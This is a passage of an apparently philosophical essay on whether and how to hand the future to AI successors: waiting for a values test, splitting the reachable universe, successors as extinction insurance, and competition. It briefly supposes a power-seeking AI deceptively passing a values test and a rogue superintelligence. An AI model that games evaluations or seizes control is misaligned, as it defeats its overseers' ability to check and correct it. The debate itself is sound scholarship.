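| How often the test is right | Value of waiting | Risk above which handing over now is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76 | 21% |
| 90% | 70.8 | 15% |
| 80% | 65.6 | 8.5% |
| 70% | 60.4 | 0.7% |

Below about 69 percent accuracy, the test is useless, because even a candidate that failed would have a better than 40 percent chance of being good. On these numbers, people should then hand over whatever the result. The test may also make one kind of mistake much more often than the other, because a bad AI that wanted power would try to pass. If the test approved every good candidate but also half the bad ones, waiting would be worth 68. If it approved all the bad ones too, waiting would be worth no more than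 handing over now.

The figures so far probably understate the case for waiting. If a bad successor filled the universe with suffering, its value might be −100 instead of 0. Handing over now would then be worth only 20, and waiting for the perfect test would be better unless the risk of losing everything exceeded 74 percent. People who rejected one candidate could also build another, and if the second also had a 60 percent chance of being good, waiting would be worth 90.4. A comment on *Eric Neyman's Shortform* similarly argues that misaligned AI should be compared with human control including any successors that humans pick. The 40 in the calculation is therefore the value of human control only if people never find a successor they trust.

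All of this assumes that the people in charge would use the test well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* challenges that assumption in a discussion of human extinction. Some people want to prevent extinction so that later generations can decide, after careful reflection, whether civilization should continue. But such reflection is only one possible outcome and, according to the essay, probably not the most likely. Thoughtful people would probably not be in charge in the futures with the most suffering, so the option would be missing where people most needed it.

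The same could happen with a handover. By the time a perfect test existed, a dictator might control the AIs and refuse to give them up to any successor, however good. If people used the test properly with probability *c* and otherwise kept control of a future worth 40, waiting would be worth 76*c* + 40(1 − *c*), which is more than 60 only if *c* is above about 56 percent. If the dictator made the human-run future worse than 40, *c* would have to be even higher. So the option argument supports waiting under institutions that can still change course, but gives much less support to human control in whatever form it takes.

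### Dividing space

A reader of Nina Panickssery's essay against succession proposed splitting the universe between two sets of values. Everything within 1 billion light years would be governed by ordinary human values, under which people's friends and families flourish in biological bodies. The rest, out to 45 billion light years, would be governed by impartial values, under which happiness matters equally wherever it occurs and there should be as much of it as possible.

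The reader called this a fair trade, though volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the human share is only 1 part in 45³, or about 0.001 percent. But most of the other side's share is worthless, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything sent from here to catch them. According to *A Map of the Universe*, signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ of the 6 × 10²² stars in the observable universe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the limit slightly further out, and notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

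If only a thirtieth of the stars are within reach, the human share of the reachable universe rises to about 0.03 percent, which is still about 80 million stars for every person now alive. Another reader thought the reachable region extends only about 10 billion light years, which would make the human share 0.1 percent.

Such an uneven split could suit both sides, because one cares much more about quantity than the other. Suppose the nearby region gives people with ordinary values 95 percent of everything they want, while those with impartial values gain in proportion to the space they control. The split then gives the first group 95 percent of what they want and the second 99.97 percent. If they fought instead, with an even chance of taking everything, each could expect only 50 percent, even before subtracting the damage from the fighting.

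The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a possible trade of this sort between people who think great futures must be recognizably human and people like Daniel Faggella, who want something radically different. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, think the most likely route to a mostly great future is partial agreement about ethics combined with trade or compromise.

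The split also changes how the continuity argument applies. If outsiders ran distant galaxies while people near Earth went on arguing and raising children, human values would continue, though they would not spread everywhere. Derek Shiller's proposal to keep a few people in small communities is a much less generous version of this split, and it would leave those people dependent on their successors' goodwill.

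Consent is harder to obtain than it looks from the percentages. One reply to the proposal was that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about for someone else's small chance of utopia. The risk comes from building AIs powerful enough to settle galaxies, and people would face it long before they received their share. No one has the authority to agree on behalf of humanity, let alone people not yet born or any aliens already living in the region. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* says that bargaining power, not fairness, determines who gets what in a compromise. People would therefore need to make the deal while they still had bargaining power.

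They would also need the deal to hold after the other side had 3,000 times their resources. If defence in space is far easier than attack, the smaller region might be safe. Carlsmith reports in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) that people often tell him they are confident of this, and he seems surprised by their confidence. Distance would also make the deal difficult to police. News of a breach at the border would take at least a billion years to reach Earth, and news of a breach far enough away would never reach it.

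Even perfect enforcement would not solve the problem of atrocities, because some people care about what happens everywhere. A reader of Panickssery's essay argued that filling one part of the universe with vegans can't make up for factory farms in another, because the animals would suffer just as much. Someone who thinks wild animals have terrible lives would not want them preserved across the whole nearby region, while someone who loves wilderness might be horrified if the impartial side abolished it elsewhere. More space makes such disagreements worse because there is room for more of whatever each side hates.

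The two sides could agree on a few rules for both regions, such as a ban on torture, but someone would have to enforce them. An authority able to inspect every galaxy and punish offenders would control the future more completely than either side. People would then have to decide whether humans or AIs should run it, which is the dispute the split was meant to avoid. Without such an authority, someone could threaten to create suffering just to win a larger share from people who couldn't bear to let it happen. Forethought warns that such threats could cancel or reverse the gains from trade.

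### Successors as insurance

Using successors as insurance is more modest, because they would take over only if humans were dying out anyway. Panickssery herself accepts that if extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. In that case, there would soon be no human valuing process left for the AIs to displace.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, develop the idea of successors as insurance for threats that arrive slowly, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses. They hold that humanity has intrinsic value, and that if extinction would destroy that value, people should try to save at least part of it. They borrow their method from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot will learn to imitate her sick daughter well enough to take the girl's place if she dies. As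 extinction approached, humanoid robots could likewise learn people's voices, memories, tastes and attachments, and carry on a society after the last of those people had died. For a sudden disaster such as nuclear war, people would have to keep some successors ready.

There could not be a robot for everyone, so someone would have to choose whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça consider the young, people with rich inner lives, those who have suffered most, and moral heroes, but they doubt that a society of kind and submissive Klaras would be the best one. They also doubt that the world could choose whom to copy by voting. They would entrust the choice to a machine-learning system that looks for the traits that are most likely to let the successors flourish and that best express "our better angels". People could vote on whether to rely on the system.

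That last step doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the system would need examples of good traits to learn from, and people who disagree about whether toughness is a virtue would disagree about the examples. Human extinction would also make the choice final, unless the robots that succeeded us could revise what they had learned. Their builders would then have less need to get every trait right.

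The most surprising part of the proposal is that the successors might not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think such robots would still preserve some value. They could behave morally without moral feelings, continue to acquire knowledge, and perhaps restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards something like humans. The last reason is the most persuasive, because the robots would then be caretakers until conscious beings existed again.

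Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, replies that few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if they became brilliant chess players or finished a novel that nobody would consciously read. For the same reason, he doubts that a world of unconscious AIs would have much value, however well they did science. The case is much stronger if the successors are conscious, so he suggests reading the proposal as a reason to study how to build and recognize conscious AI.

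Erler also worries that work on successors would take resources away from preventing extinction. Whether this matters depends on how valuable the successors would be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of extinction and a human future is worth 100. Spending a budget on prevention would reduce the risk to 9 percent, which adds 1 to the expected value. Spending it instead on successors that had an even chance of working if humans went extinct would add 0.1 × 0.5 × their value, which is more than 1 only if they are worth more than 20. At a value of 60 they would add 3, but at 5, which may be too high for Erler's sleepwalkers, they would add only 0.25.

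Building successors as insurance can also make extinction more likely. If successors worth 60 raised the risk of extinction from 10 percent to more than about 14 percent, people would do better without them. The added risk could come from the successors themselves, or from leaders who worried less about extinction once they had a replacement for humanity.

AI is also a likely cause of the disaster, and successors are poor insurance in that case. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might defeat a rogue superintelligence. Erler points out that anyone who had built AIs able to do that would already have solved the problem of AI safety, and could use those AIs to save humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue AI would itself be a kind of successor, since humans made and educated it. Erler finds this unlikely for a system that people designed only as a tool,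 and that might, for example, give everyone cancer to find a cure sooner. He accepts, though, that thinking only about prevention would be irresponsible, since prevention may fail.

### If competition chooses the values

All these proposals assume that somebody will choose what the successors are like. But Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists evolutionary forces among the things that could guide the future instead of deliberate choices. Bentham's Bulldog, in his handoff essay for Forethought, also fears that amoral profit-maximizing AIs could take most of the world's resources.

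Aligned AIs might seem to prevent this. Carlsmith compares them to a security guard hired to protect your children. The guard does the work, but your values direct it, so you don't need to be good at fighting. Similarly, people who could no longer compete as workers or soldiers could have AIs compete for them.

This hope relies on Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*, that good values are not in themselves a disadvantage. If someone who wants happy lives competes with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, both can gather resources in the same way until the end, when one makes people happy and the other makes paperclips. They also have a reason to avoid wasting resources on an arms race, because both need resources left over for their goals.

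Carlsmith's main counterexample is a civilization that wants only to grow, which he calls a locust. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy could copy that strategy, and a treaty against burning galaxies would offer the locusts nothing they want. Good values might have other disadvantages. Decent agents may refuse to lie or to exploit anyone, and they may have fragile human bodies to protect. Agents who want their successors to share their values must also spend time checking that they do, a step that indifferent agents can skip.

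A civilization that grows slightly slower than its rival might still get a large share of the stars if expansion eventually ends. Suppose two civilizations start with one star each. The careless one doubles its stars in every period, while the careful one multiplies its stars by 1.98 because it checks its successors. By the time they have claimed all 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars, after about 70 periods, the careful civilization holds a third of them. If it had grown by a factor of 1.9 instead, it would hold less than 3 percent. Real expansion would be slower, because nothing can travel faster than light, and if the careless civilization could then attack, the competition would continue after all the stars were claimed.

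A future shaped by competition might not be worthless. Carlsmith notes that his locusts would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and fight wars, and that consciousness may come with any mind that understands itself well enough. Their world could be varied, as nature is, rather than endlessly repetitive. Competition might also eliminate rigid paperclip maximizers, if they refused to adopt better designs for fear of losing their goal. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that unlimited competition would be really bad, and thinks this is reason enough not to just let it happen. The usual remedy is to forbid people from creating such agents, or to limit how fast anyone may expand or arm. He finds this frightening too, because a power able to enforce those rules could become a tyranny or stop all growth and discovery.

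People who wait could also lose everything by being overtaken by a less patient rival. That danger counts towards the 21 percent risk they can accept, and may well be the largest part of it. They also learn less from testing a candidate's values if competition will later change those values. Suppose a good successor had an even chance of turning bad, while human control was still worth 40. Handing over now would be worth 30 and waiting for a perfect test 46, so people could accept a risk of up to 35 percent while they waited. But competition would change a human-run world too. If it reduced the value of human control to 20, waiting would be worth 38 and the acceptable risk would be back at 21 percent.

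Dividing space is the proposal most vulnerable to competition, since even a few locusts across the border could outgrow everyone who kept the agreement. Successors built as insurance would be less vulnerable at first, because they would have no human rivals. But Lavazza and Vilaça expect that robots competing for scarce energy might become aggressive, even if the people they copied were kind. Their builders would therefore have to give them a way to share energy as well as a good character.
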